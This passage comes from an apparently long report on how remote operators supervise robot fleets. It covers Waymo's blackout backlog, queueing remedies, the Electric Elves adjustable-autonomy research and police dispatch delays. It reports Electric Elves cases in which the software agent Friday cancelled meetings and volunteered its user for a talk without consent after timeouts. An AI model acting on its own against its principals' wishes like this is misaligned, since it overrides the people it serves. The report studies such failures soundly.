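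Fortune reported at the time that Waymo operated hundreds of cars in San Francisco, so the 1,500 figure may include cars that stalled more than once.

Waymo also acknowledged at the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed answers on its phone line for first responders. City officials called its response times unacceptably slow and said one response had taken almost an hour. The same arrangement can work well on an ordinary day. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer in Austin, Texas, got into a Waymo car within about 30 seconds and, while in contact with the company, switched it to manual control and drove it into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes.

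Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day, but so many asked for confirmation within a short time that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

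This account fits the queue above quite well, because cars that normally asked a question only occasionally all began asking it often in the same few hours. But Waymo's account omits the number of requests and the waiting times, so outsiders cannot check how much of the delay came from a lack of operators. Before the company's explanation appeared, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* whether the mobile network might have failed, or the cars might have rejected all the operators' advice. He also suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could create spiralling delays, longer than a shortage of operators alone would cause. Waymo's explanation makes the first two possibilities less likely but is compatible with the third.

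Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem the depot's queue leaves out. If an operator answers a request from a car stuck behind another Waymo, neither car moves. Operators have to free specific cars in the right order, which is hard if the software treats each car's request separately. The same could happen to patrol robots in a narrow warehouse aisle.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Waymo paused the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. The software and the operational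 problem were not entirely separate, though, since the software decided when to ask for help, and Waymo's main remedy was to change it.

Missy Cummings, whose experiments had shown how long drones wait for a busy operator, wanted the federal government to regulate remote operations. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she called for backup operators in case of a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman argued that companies should have to get more permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, to make sure they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman worried most about an earthquake, when thousands of stopped cars could block the roads ambulances need.

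About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, two months after the blackout, according to Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). Axios put the fleet at more than 3,000 cars at the time, or about 43 for each agent. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* adds that the agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of operators to cars or say when the company would increase its capacity.

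If each answer took one minute (an assumption), 70 agents would need about 21 minutes to answer one question from each of 1,500 cars. On a normal day, they could answer about one question per car per hour and stay below the 70% limit. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help. Senator Markey's office asked the self-driving companies for that figure as part of an investigation, and all of them refused to provide it.

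Another jam followed on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that other robotaxis lined up behind one disabled car instead of driving around it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Nothing in these reports suggests that operators were overloaded, and a faster answer would not have helped the cars with empty batteries, because they had to be towed.

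### Remedies and what they cost

Suppose again that an event drives the 40 robots to thirty requests an hour each. The same approximation gives a rough comparison of the remedies:

| Change | Working | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 34 |
| Answer urgent requests first | 6 | 34 |
| Six operators instead of three | 12 | 28 |
| Half as many requests | 12 | 28 |
| Each answer applies to three robots | 18 | 22 |
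| Withdraw 20 robots | 6 | 14 |

**Triage** means answering the most urgent requests first. It can shorten the waits that matter most, but it doesn't get more robots moving. If one request in ten is urgent, those requests wait about 20 seconds during the overload, while the rest wait more than ten minutes. On an ordinary night, triage would cut the average urgent wait from 27 seconds to about 10 and add two seconds to the others. Waymo told the hearing that it had set up such a system.

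A bad triage ranking can be worse than none. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security guard whose screen shows the cameras with the most movement, which in a windstorm are the ones pointed at trees. If the ranking favours robots that have made no progress, one with a broken wheel stays at the top all night. Showing each camera in turn avoids these problems, but a fast intruder may slip past while the guard is watching another camera. Guards could also choose from a summary of every robot, but choosing takes longer as the fleet grows. Judging by the experiments of Crandall and colleagues, software should probably suggest which robot to help next and let the operator overrule the suggestion.

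Reserve staff are expensive for what they achieve. Going from three operators to six gets only six more robots moving, and clearing the queue with staff alone would take more than 20 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal night. Several sites can share a reserve, but a regional power cut would hit many of them at once. The queue fills within minutes, so someone who needs half an hour to get to a desk will arrive too late to prevent the backlog. Training supervisors and office staff to answer the simplest questions would be cheaper, but they would have little practice.

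**Applying one answer to many robots** works well if they are all asking the same thing. An operator who knows that the power is out can tell every robot at a site that the dark gate lights are not a fault. Waymo did something similar when it began giving its whole fleet information about power outages. But a mistake also reaches every robot. An intruder might even cut the power to prompt that answer, then walk through a gate the robots now ignore. The control room can reduce this risk by limiting each shared answer to one site, one type of question and perhaps half an hour, and by never applying it to a person inside the fence.

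**Sending fewer requests** adds nothing to wages, and halving the requests reduces each operator's load as much as doubling the staff. But the robots then make more decisions alone, and some will be wrong. Since robots wait longer for answers when operators are busy, the control room could send them the current waiting time so that they save minor questions until later. Answering requests may not speed up the work. In a simulation of 4 to 10 robots dismantling nuclear equipment, Bolarinwa and colleagues found that tasks took longer when a human intervened, whatever the number of robots, but went faster when the human worked alongside them.

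**Withdrawing robots early** may reduce patrolling very little. At 30 requests an hour, the operators can keep only six robots going, whether the fleet has 40 or 20. Withdrawing 20 of the 40 therefore still leaves six working, and each remaining robot waits much less time for help. The three participants who kept some of their robots out of the building had discovered this.

Withdrawing taxis loses fares and strands passengers. Waymo also had to bring its cars back to their depots in waves, after having them pull over. A security firm faces a different trade-off, because a robot that stops on patrol can still film the fence, which it can't do from its charger. Withdrawal would also leave part of the site without patrols while the lights are out. The firm should therefore bring back the robots from places that fixed cameras or guards already cover, and do it in the first few minutes, while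 the robots can still return without an operator's help.

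## What a robot does while nobody answers

A robot that has asked for help and received no reply cannot tell whether the operator is busy with another robot, away from the desk or about to answer. It can keep waiting, do something to reduce the harm from waiting, ask someone else or act alone. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked out how to combine these options in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, after a simpler design had caused trouble in their own office.

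### The Electric Elves

The Electric Elves software helped a research group at the University of Southern California organise its working day. Each member had a program called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and put its user forward to give talks. Friday had a problem that patrol robots also have. It often had to decide questions that its user knew more about, such as whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user often didn't reply, and meanwhile the other people were waiting in the meeting room.

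The first version learned from its user's past answers when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. This worked better, but when the group ran the system around the clock, it made four bad mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
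- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a timeout.

With a single handover, nobody makes the decision if the person doesn't answer. The time limit fixed this by returning the decision to the program, but the program had called for help because its own judgement was poor.

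### Planning the whole sequence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that can include asking a person, waiting, buying time and acting alone. They write each strategy as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the software agent, and D buys time, for example by postponing a meeting for 15 minutes. In H(5)A, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then acts alone, as the unsuccessful version of Friday did. In HDHA, the agent asks, buys time, asks again and then acts alone. The sequence stops as soon as the human or the agent decides.

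To compare strategies, the agent needs four things:

- Q, the expected quality of a decision, with one value for the human and one for the agent. A decider who is usually right can still score badly if the rare mistakes are disastrous. Q may change over time as new information comes in.
- P(t), the distribution of response times, which gives the probability that the person answers at each moment.
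- W(t), the cost of having waited until time t. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline, when delay has done all the harm it can.
- The value and the price of buying time. A delay worth 15 minutes moves the clock for W back by 15 minutes, in return for a fixed cost.

For a strategy of asking, waiting until time T and then acting alone, these combine as follows:

expected value = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_human(t) − W(t)] dt + (probability of no answer by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

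The integral covers every moment at which the person might answer, and counts the quality of the answer minus a penalty for the time spent waiting. The rest of the formula covers the case where the person doesn't answer. The agent then makes its own decision, and the penalty for the whole wait still applies.

Arranging a delay helps only if each further minute of waiting does more harm than the one before. When a meeting starts late, the first minute is a small nuisance but the twentieth is a serious one, so postponing the meeting is useful. If every minute does the same harm, postponing saves nothing, and the agent is left with the drawbacks of the delay.

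Scerri and colleagues proved that no strategy is best in all circumstances. In a worked example where the harm from waiting grows quickly, they found that getting extra time is most valuable when the person's chance of answering is moderate. Someone who rarely answers probably won't use the extra time, and someone who answers quickly doesn't need it. They also concluded that if the harm grows at a steady rate and the person's chance of answering in the next minute stays the same, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely, because its situation never changes.

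A patrol robot can seldom count on that, because every silent minute makes it less likely that anyone is at the desk.

### How long the robot should wait

Suppose the depot's robot asks about a person at the fence. The operator's decision is worth 10, the robot's own is worth 6, and each minute of waiting costs 1. An operator who is at the desk answers after two minutes on average, with an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of an answer in the next few seconds is the same however long the robot has already waited. But an operator is at the desk only 80% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

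1. Of 100 requests, 80 reach someone and 20 reach an empty desk. After t minutes, 80 × e^(−t/2) of the 80 are still unanswered, and so are all of the 20. If the robot has heard nothing, the chance that someone is there is therefore 80e^(−t/2) ÷ (80e^(−t/2) + 20).
2. An operator who is there answers at a rate of 0.5 per minute, and the answer improves the decision by 10 − 6 = 4. Waiting therefore gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 per minute, multiplied by the chance that someone is there.
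3. Waiting costs 1 per minute, so it pays as long as 2 × the chance is greater than 1, or in other words as long as the chance is above 0.5.
4. The chance falls to 0.5 when 80e^(−t/2) = 20. This gives e^(−t/2) = 1/4 and t = 2 × ln 4, or about 2.8 minutes.

By then, operators have answered 60 of the 100 requests. Another 20 have been assigned to an operator who hasn't answered them yet, and the other 20 haven't been assigned to anyone.

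| Longest wait before acting alone | Chance of an answer in time | Chance that someone is there if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80% | 6.00 |
| 1 minute | 31% | 71% | 6.43 |
| 2.8 minutes | 60% | 50% | 6.65 |
| 5 minutes | 73% | 25% | 6.47 |
| 10 minutes | 79% | 3% | 5.59 |

The exact limit on how long the robot waits for an operator doesn't matter much. Any limit up to nearly eight minutes is better than acting at once, but a robot without a limit would eventually lose more by waiting than it would gain from the operator's decision.

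If the operator were certain to be there, waiting would always be the better choice, because each minute would gain 2 points and lose 1. The expected value would be 10 minus 2 points for two minutes of waiting, or 8. Telling the robot from the start whether the desk was staffed would therefore help a lot. It would wait in the 80% of cases when someone was there and act at once in the rest, for an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6, almost a full point more than with the best time limit. An "I'm looking at it" button on the operator's screen would provide part of this benefit and cost far less than another operator.

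How long the robot should wait also depends on how good its judgement is. If its own decision were worth 8, it should act at once. If it were worth only 2, it should wait about five minutes. If operators were at the desk less than half the time, the original robot shouldn't wait at all, although it should still send the request in case someone sees it.

A robot can also reduce the harm from waiting. Suppose a warning through the loudspeaker makes the person at the fence hesitate, so that each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5 points instead of 1. The robot can then wait about five minutes, and the expected value rises from 6.65 to 7.70. The warning is worth giving unless it does more than about one point of harm, for instance by annoying an employee.

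The exponential distribution makes the calculation easy but may not match response times in a real control room. If operators who answer at all nearly always do so within 30 seconds, a minute of silence already means the desk is probably empty. The depot could check this by recording how long operators take to answer.

### What happened after the change

The second version of Electric Elves used a Markov decision process, which lists the situations Friday can get into, with the probabilities and penalties of each action, and calculates the best action in each situation. A single meeting had 2,800 such situations. Users took five minutes on average to answer Friday at their computer and an hour on a handheld device, so the best strategy changed when they left the office.

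In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, the calculated values for a small meeting with the user in the office were 14.8 for acting alone, 41.9 for asking first and then acting alone, and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the building, asking first was worth no more than acting alone, and waiting indefinitely was worth about −200,000,000,000,000,000. That last figure results from the assumption that the penalty for waiting rises exponentially, and shouldn't be taken as an estimate of what any meeting is worth.

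Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings postponed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own. It never repeated any of the four bad mistakes. It chose one long postponement instead of many short ones, and the researchers barred it from postponing the same meeting a fourth time. Most of the remaining errors were questions asked a few minutes too early. Some users began arriving at meetings a minute or two early in case Friday classed them as late.

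This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for security robots. The users included the people who had built the system, there was no comparison group, and the worst outcome was a wasted hour. The researchers also tested the idea on randomly generated groups of deciders, with the harm from waiting growing exponentially. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. If waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the best decider and keep waiting for an answer. The agent did better to wait only briefly for that decider and then act itself when the harm grew quickly.

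A simple rule was sometimes enough. The stakes and response times hardly varied when choosing who would speak at research meetings, so the researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for bids and then decided. The two versions closed the bidding at nearly the same times. A depot whose robot asks the same kind of question every night may need only a well-chosen time limit.

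As the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting increased, Friday asked more often up to a point and then less often. At the highest penalties, it acted alone despite its poor judgement because the penalty for waiting was too great. By the same logic, a security robot would act alone in the most urgent situations, which are also the ones where a mistake could hurt someone.

### Deadlines and disagreements

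The waiting rule above has no deadline, but many emergencies do. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) studies a simulated city in which a human commander and six software-controlled fire engines have seconds to decide which fires to fight. The human takes about three seconds to decide and the software about half a second, but the human's decisions save more buildings on average.

If the human has control, the best plan is to wait for a decision until 3.6 seconds remain before the deadline, then give control to the software. The software should therefore take over even when the person is certainly there and working on the problem, because even a good decision is useless after the deadline.

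Schurr and colleagues also allowed for the person being wrong. Their software can dispute an order that it predicts will do serious damage, but this also takes time. In their tests, the fires got out of control after 8.7 seconds. Software that took account of the time left before disputing an order saved more buildings than software that always obeyed or always refused, although its advantage shrank as disputes took longer. A computer program played the human, so the tests don't show how a real commander would react to being contradicted.

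At the depot, the operator might reply "he looks fine to me" about a man whose bolt cutters are visible only on the robot's side camera. If there is time, the robot should send the image from that camera and ask again.

### Learning who answers

In the worked example, the robot knows that the operator is there 80% of the time, but a real robot would have to learn this figure. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) describes a robot that estimates each potential helper's availability (the probability of getting any answer) and accuracy (the probability that an answer is correct). Every unanswered question lowers the estimate of availability.

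In one simulation, a robot estimated how often two helpers were available. The true rates were 70% and 40%. The robot began by assuming that neither helper ever answered, and after 5,000 runs its estimates were 67% and 41%. A robot that sends three requests a night would need more than four years to make 5,000 requests, but it doesn't need that much precision. If an operator has answered 14 of 20 requests, the true rate is probably between 48% and 85%, which is enough to tell whether the desk is usually staffed or usually empty. Separate estimates for each hour would be more useful, since an operator may be reliable at midnight and asleep at 4 a.m., but they would take longer to learn.

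In Rosenthal and colleagues' model, a robot that gets no answer takes the best action that doesn't involve asking, rather than asking the same person again. Repeating a measurement can help with a noisy sensor, but they assume that an absent person will still be absent a moment later. They also assume that an unanswered question has no penalty. That may be true for a robot lost in a corridor, but when a robot is watching a burglar, each minute without an answer gives the burglar more time.

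CoBot, an office robot at Carnegie Mellon University, has no arms, so it needs someone to press the lift buttons. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) have it wait at the lift. If nobody helps within a set time, it drives to an office to fetch someone. It chooses the office based on the distance, the chance that the person is in and willing to come, and how often it has already bothered that person. If the person refuses or is out, it removes that office from its list and tries the next.

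These values come from a survey of 50 people, who wanted the robot to ask them less often after an unnecessary trip. If they had walked to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% were willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if someone else had turned up who could have pressed the button. A guard may also be less willing to help again after driving across the depot and finding that the operator has just dealt with the problem, so a robot that asks a second person for help should cancel that request as soon as the first person answers.

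### Choosing the fallback action

When the time limit runs out, the robot needs a fallback action, and "act alone" can mean several things.

| Fallback action | When it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The robot doesn't know whether the way is clear | It blocks a gate, an exit or an ambulance |
| Retreat | Someone is attacking the robot, or its battery is low | Nobody sees what happens next, and an intruder learns how to drive it away |
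| Keep watching | A theft is under way but nobody is in danger | It records the loss without preventing it |
| Speak to the person | The person will probably leave if challenged | It annoys an employee or provokes someone violent |
| Alert someone else | Delay could cause serious harm | It wastes a guard's time, or sends police to confront an innocent person |

A robot can do several of these at once, such as speaking to someone and keeping watch while it phones the guard. It can alert someone else only if the command link still works or it has another way to call. When the link has failed, it has to rely on its lost-link behaviour.

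A fallback action can be judged by whether people can still put things right when they return. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) calls a machine's situation a live state if the machine can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and a dead end if it cannot. The Curiosity rover on Mars enters a safe mode when something is wrong and waits for instructions from Earth. A rover that ran out of power and could no longer recharge would be at a dead end. Zilberstein suggests that the machine should put staying in a live state ahead of finishing its task efficiently.

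A patrol robot can follow this advice by keeping enough charge to get home and avoiding places it cannot leave. Zilberstein's guarantee, however, assumes that a person will respond eventually. A Mars rover can wait for its engineers, but a thief may leave a depot with the goods before anyone responds, even if the robot is unharmed.

### Why stopping is not always safest

A self-driving vehicle that cannot or should not finish its trip should reach a "minimal risk condition". SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 4, the vehicle has to reach this condition without relying on a person to take over. Depending on the fault, it might stop in its lane, pull over or drive to a car park.

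This definition covers only the risk of a crash. A robotaxi stopped at a dark junction may be unlikely to hit anyone, but during the San Francisco blackout, stopped robotaxis delayed an ambulance and blocked firefighters.

Moving to a supposedly safer place can also do harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a side impact, but after hitting the pedestrian the car should have stayed where it was.

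Stopping reduces risk less for a patrol robot than for a car, because a robot moving at walking pace is unlikely to kill anyone if it continues. Most of the risk comes from whatever made the robot ask for help, so a sensible definition of minimal risk for a security robot would include the harm that happens while it does nothing. For example, standing still may be the right response to a man who is smoking but the wrong one if he has collapsed.

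### What silence may authorise

Under one simple rule, a robot that gets no answer could take only actions that a person can undo later. It could not tip over a ladder with somebody on it, but it could keep filming, turn on a light or call the guard, whom the operator can send back.

There are strong reasons for the rule that silence shouldn't give a robot more power over people. Silence doesn't show whether the operator would have agreed, since the desk may be empty or the operator may still be thinking. The robot asked because its own judgement was uncertain, and its judgement doesn't improve when a timer runs out. If it takes a reversible action, an operator who returns after five minutes can still correct it. An intruder can also cause silence by jamming the link or keeping the operator busy with false alarms, and could turn the robot against the staff if silence gave it more power.

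The main objection is that doing nothing may be irreversible too. Someone who has collapsed by the fence could die while the robot spends ten minutes filming. By Zilberstein's test, a thief's escape is as much a dead end as a flat battery, so a robot that protects its own ability to act may still lose the only options that matter to the depot's operators.

Reversible actions are also hard to identify. The operator can cancel a call to the police, but not after officers have pointed guns at an employee. A locked gate can be opened in a second, but that may be too late for someone trapped behind it in a fire. The harm from reversible actions can also add up, as it did when one meeting was postponed 50 times. A cancelled meeting can be rescheduled, so the rule wouldn't have prevented two of the four mistakes that led Scerri and colleagues to redesign their system.

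The objections are good reasons to amend the rule but not to abandon it. The depot should judge an action by its worst likely effect on people, and by whether anyone can undo that effect in time. It should also decide in advance what the robot may do in an emergency. If the manager has approved a standing instruction to call an ambulance for anyone who lies motionless for a minute, the robot already has a person's permission to make that call at night when nobody answers. It will sometimes call an ambulance for a man asleep on the grass, which does some harm, but usually less than leaving a heart attack unreported.

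The opposite approach treats silence as consent, like the drone software that fired its weapons unless Cummings and Mitchell's operators objected in time. This is quick when the operator is watching and agrees, but the software does the same thing when the operator is away. That is fine for rerouting a patrol around a puddle, but not for anything that can injure someone, because the robot would act as if the absent operator had ordered it to.

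Electric Elves offers a practical way to set such limits. Its users could forbid certain actions in certain situations, even if the software calculated that they were best. Some didn't let Friday, the software assistant, move meetings to lunchtime, and users could also forbid it to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. Friday then looked for the best remaining strategy.

If such bans rule out every action in some situation, the software avoids that situation and any action that might lead to it. Suppose the depot forbade its robot to speak, call, move or wait when it was near a stranger and the operator was silent. The robot would then avoid getting near strangers when the operator might not answer, and might never leave its charger. The depot should therefore always permit at least one action, and "keep watching" is usually the safest.

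### A plan for the depot

Suppose the robot sees someone start to cut the fence at 2 a.m. As in the earlier example, the thief needs six minutes to get away with the goods, the guard's drive takes four, and it takes 30 seconds to call him. The depot could give the robot this plan:

| Time since the request | What the robot does if nobody has answered | What a late answer can change |
|---|---|---|
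| 0 seconds | Asks the operator, records and keeps the person in view | Everything |
| 30 seconds | Turns on its lights and warns the person | The operator can apologise to an employee |
| 90 seconds | Calls the guard directly and tells the operator that it has done so | The operator can call the guard back |
| 6 minutes | Reports which way the thief went and saves the video | The operator can pass it to the police |

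With the response times from the worked example, the operator answers within 90 seconds in only 42% of cases. If no answer has come by then, there is still a 65% chance that someone is at the desk, and the waiting rule alone would have the robot wait more than a minute longer. But the guard would then arrive too late, so the robot follows the deadline and calls him at 90 seconds. It doesn't call him at the start because most of its alarms are false, and a guard who has driven out twenty times for nothing may not hurry for the next call.

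The plan should be slower if the person is only standing there. A minute of waiting might then count for 0.25 instead of 1, and the same four steps give a limit of about 6.7 minutes. If the person starts cutting the fence, the robot should switch to the faster plan at once.

After six minutes, the theft is over, so waiting longer does almost no further harm. The robot can leave its report in the operator's queue, marked as no longer urgent, and check the hole in the fence for a second thief.

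## When no officer or second robot can be sent

Suppose the command link works and the depot's operator answers at once. The video shows a man cutting the fence, but the only guard on duty is half an hour away at another site. The operator calls the police, who have to prioritize the theft against other emergencies in the city.

### How dispatchers rank calls

In most American cities, a call taker asks what is happening and where, gives the call a priority and passes it to a dispatcher, who assigns an officer. The Oakland City Auditor's *Inadequate 9-1-1 Staffing and Outdated Beat Boundaries* (2025) sets out the ranking in Oakland, California. Priority 0 is for catastrophes and officers in danger. Priority 1 is for immediate threats to life, such as violence or weapons. Priority 2, which includes burglar alarms, is for crimes that have just happened or are under way and could lead to violence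 or damage. Priorities 3 and 4 are for non-emergencies such as abandoned cars.

A call's priority also determines which officers the dispatcher can use. For a Priority 1 call, the dispatcher can send any free officer in Oakland or pull one away from a less urgent job. A Priority 2 call generally waits for an officer from the same patrol area, and sending one from another area requires permission from the commanders of both. An officer who is free and only a mile from the depot could therefore be in a different patrol area and need that permission. The dispatcher might not know the officer is nearby, because Oakland had installed GPS in its patrol cars but had not switched it on.

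In 2022, the median response time in Oakland was nine minutes for Priority 1 calls and two and a quarter hours for Priority 2. (The auditor's text dates the second figure to 2019, but the chart shows 2022.) Driving took about nine minutes of the Priority 2 time, and nearly all the rest was spent waiting for an officer to become free. The median wait for an officer was 84 minutes in the west of the city and 203 minutes in the east, where fewer officers dealt with more violent crime. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are over four hours, but they come from incomplete records.

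The thief at the depot needs six minutes, so even a typical Priority 1 response would arrive three minutes too late. A typical Priority 2 response would arrive long after he had unloaded the goods somewhere else.

The operator may also have trouble reaching a call taker. In 2024, nearly a third of Oakland's 911 callers waited more than a minute for an answer. An operator in another city can't reach Oakland by dialling 911, which normally connects callers to their own local centre. The operator needs Oakland's ten-digit emergency number, and staff answer 911 calls before calls to that number.

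### Why nobody is free

The usual explanation is a shortage of officers. On 1 January 2025, San José had filled 998 of its 1,172 sworn officer posts, according to the San José City Auditor's *Police Staffing, Expenditures, and Workload Follow-Up Report* (2026). In the 2024–25 financial year, police took an average of 8.1 minutes to respond to Priority 1 calls, against a target of 6, and 27.8 minutes for Priority 2 calls, against a target of 11. Both averages were slower than five years earlier, although police had responded to roughly 40,000 fewer calls. In Vallejo, California, the median response time quadrupled between 2019 and 2024 while staffing and the number of calls fell, according to Open Vallejo's *As Vallejo police force shrinks 911 response times soar* (2024).

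These averages depend on which calls a department counts. More than 20% of San José's Priority 1 calls turned out to be less urgent during the response, and officers took longer to reach them. Without those calls, the average falls from 8.1 to 7.0 minutes and the median is 6.2. For Priority 2, the median is 14 minutes, about half the published average. A security firm estimating response times for its own calls should ask for the median and the nighttime figure.

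Chicago police use the term "radio assignments pending" for a period when a district has no unit that a dispatcher can send, as they told the advocacy group Wirepoints for *225,000 priority 911 calls in Chicago go unanswered so far in 2023* (2023). The period ends only when officers have reached every delayed high-priority call. In *If you’re shot, robbed or assaulted in Chicago, there’s a 50/50 chance* (2024), Wirepoints found that no officer was immediately available for nearly 127,000 of 256,000 high-priority calls in part of 2024. That count doesn't show how long people then waited, and the city's records may not show it either. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the police had not changed their policy or training on recording response times, which the office had criticised in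 2023.

Hiring more officers may not fully solve the problem, because "no officer available" can mean that the department has assigned its officers to other work. Chicago has rapid-response officers whose original job was to take most 911 calls. Wesley Skogan, a professor emeritus at Northwestern University, told Injustice Watch that the department had moved them to other priorities, such as traffic stops.

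### Burglar alarms and Seattle's rule

Police give alarms low priority because few turn out to involve a crime. Seattle's police received around 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023 and linked 4% of them to a confirmed crime, according to *Seattle police will need supporting evidence to respond to alarm calls*. The true share of break-ins may be slightly higher, since a burglar who runs when the siren starts can leave no trace. At 4%, officers make 25 trips for each confirmed crime. If each trip takes 24 minutes, the median time Oakland's officers spend on a Priority 2 call, they spend ten hours per confirmed crime.

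On 1 October 2024, Seattle adopted a policy called verified response. Police no longer respond to an alarm from a motion detector or door sensor alone. Someone must also supply evidence of a break-in or attempted break-in, and the City of Seattle's *Monitored Alarms* lists audio, video, panic alarms and eyewitnesses as examples. Officers still respond to every panic, robbery and duress alarm, which a person sets off on purpose. If they respond to a burglar alarm that proves false, the alarm company pays $115, according to the city's *Alarm System Monitoring*.

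The alarm industry objected strongly. Margulies (2025), in *SIAC Alert*, complained that the police gave less than a month's notice and held no public hearing, although the change affected 65,000 customers. According to Fox News, company representatives told the city council that the change left people "stranded and vulnerable". The industry's national coalition would apply such a rule only to customers with repeated false alarms. This has some logic, because an alarm that goes off after five silent years is better evidence of a burglar than one that goes off every week. But a department with too few officers would save less time than if the rule covered everyone.

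Good evidence on how the policy has worked is hard to find. Overall crime in Seattle fell 18% in 2025, the policy's first full calendar year, according to the Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026). That figure covers everything from theft to homicide, so it doesn't show whether burglars took advantage of the rule or whether officers reached other callers sooner. A useful evaluation would compare burglary losses at buildings with alarms, and response times for other calls, before and after the change.

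### Does a robot's video count as verification?

Seattle's published examples include video but don't mention robots. Footage of a man cutting the depot's fence would probably qualify because it shows someone trying to get in illegally, but footage of him just standing beside it would not. A "person detected" alert on its own is little better than a motion sensor alarm. The operator therefore has to watch the video before calling and describe what the man is doing.

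Even with good video, the call may have to wait in a queue. A theft in progress at the depot would probably be Priority 2 in Oakland, where it could wait for hours. San José puts major felonies in progress under Priority 1, so the same footage might bring an officer there in about seven minutes. In either city, a weapon or an injured person would raise the priority. That gives the operator good reason to check the man's hands, but it also tempts operators to exaggerate, and a false report of a gun could get somebody shot.

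Nobody seems to have published a comparison of police response times for alarms with and without a robot's video. Video could plausibly speed up the response where police require verification, because they would not respond to an unverified alarm. Elsewhere, the claim of a faster response is a sales argument, which a buyer can check by asking the local dispatch centre how it would rank an alarm call with robot video.

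### Sending a drone instead

Police departments have mainly tried to fill the gap with drones that fly to emergency calls. Dallas began its programme in May 2026 with eight drones on the roofs of fire stations, each covering a two-mile radius. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD’s Drone as First Responder program* describes one flight, which went roughly as follows:

1. A caller reports an angry man in the street waving a gun. Patrol cars set off, and a police pilot who is monitoring incoming calls decides to launch.
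2. The drone leaves a fire station less than a mile away, climbs to 400 feet and flies in a straight line to the scene.
3. The pilot sees that the man has a phone in his right hand and nothing in his left, and radios this to the officers with a description of his clothes and the direction he is walking.
4. The officers turn off their sirens and approach more slowly.

The drone saves time by avoiding traffic and the wait for an assignment. In Chula Vista, California, which started the country's first drone first-responder programme in 2018, operators can launch before the dispatcher has finished processing the call, according to Government Technology. The command link usually has some protection against losing the connection. Drones in Warren, Michigan, carry both an ordinary radio and a mobile-network modem, according to WVPE's *Warren’s police and fire departments launch drone first-responder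 program* (2026).

Police departments publish figures like these:

| Programme | Calls | Drone first on scene | Closed without an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, 2018 to May 2026 | Over 25,000 | 17,170 (about 69%) | 4,629 (about 19%) |
| Fresno, first months of 2026 | 275 | Not given | About 20% |
| Denver, trial from October 2025 | 215 | Over 80% | Not given |

DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reported the Chula Vista figures, Fenley reported the Fresno figures in *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*, and CBS News reported the Denver figures in *Pilot program using drones helps Denver police respond to emergency calls*. All of these figures came from the police. Denver paid nothing for its trial, presumably because the supplier hoped to win a contract.

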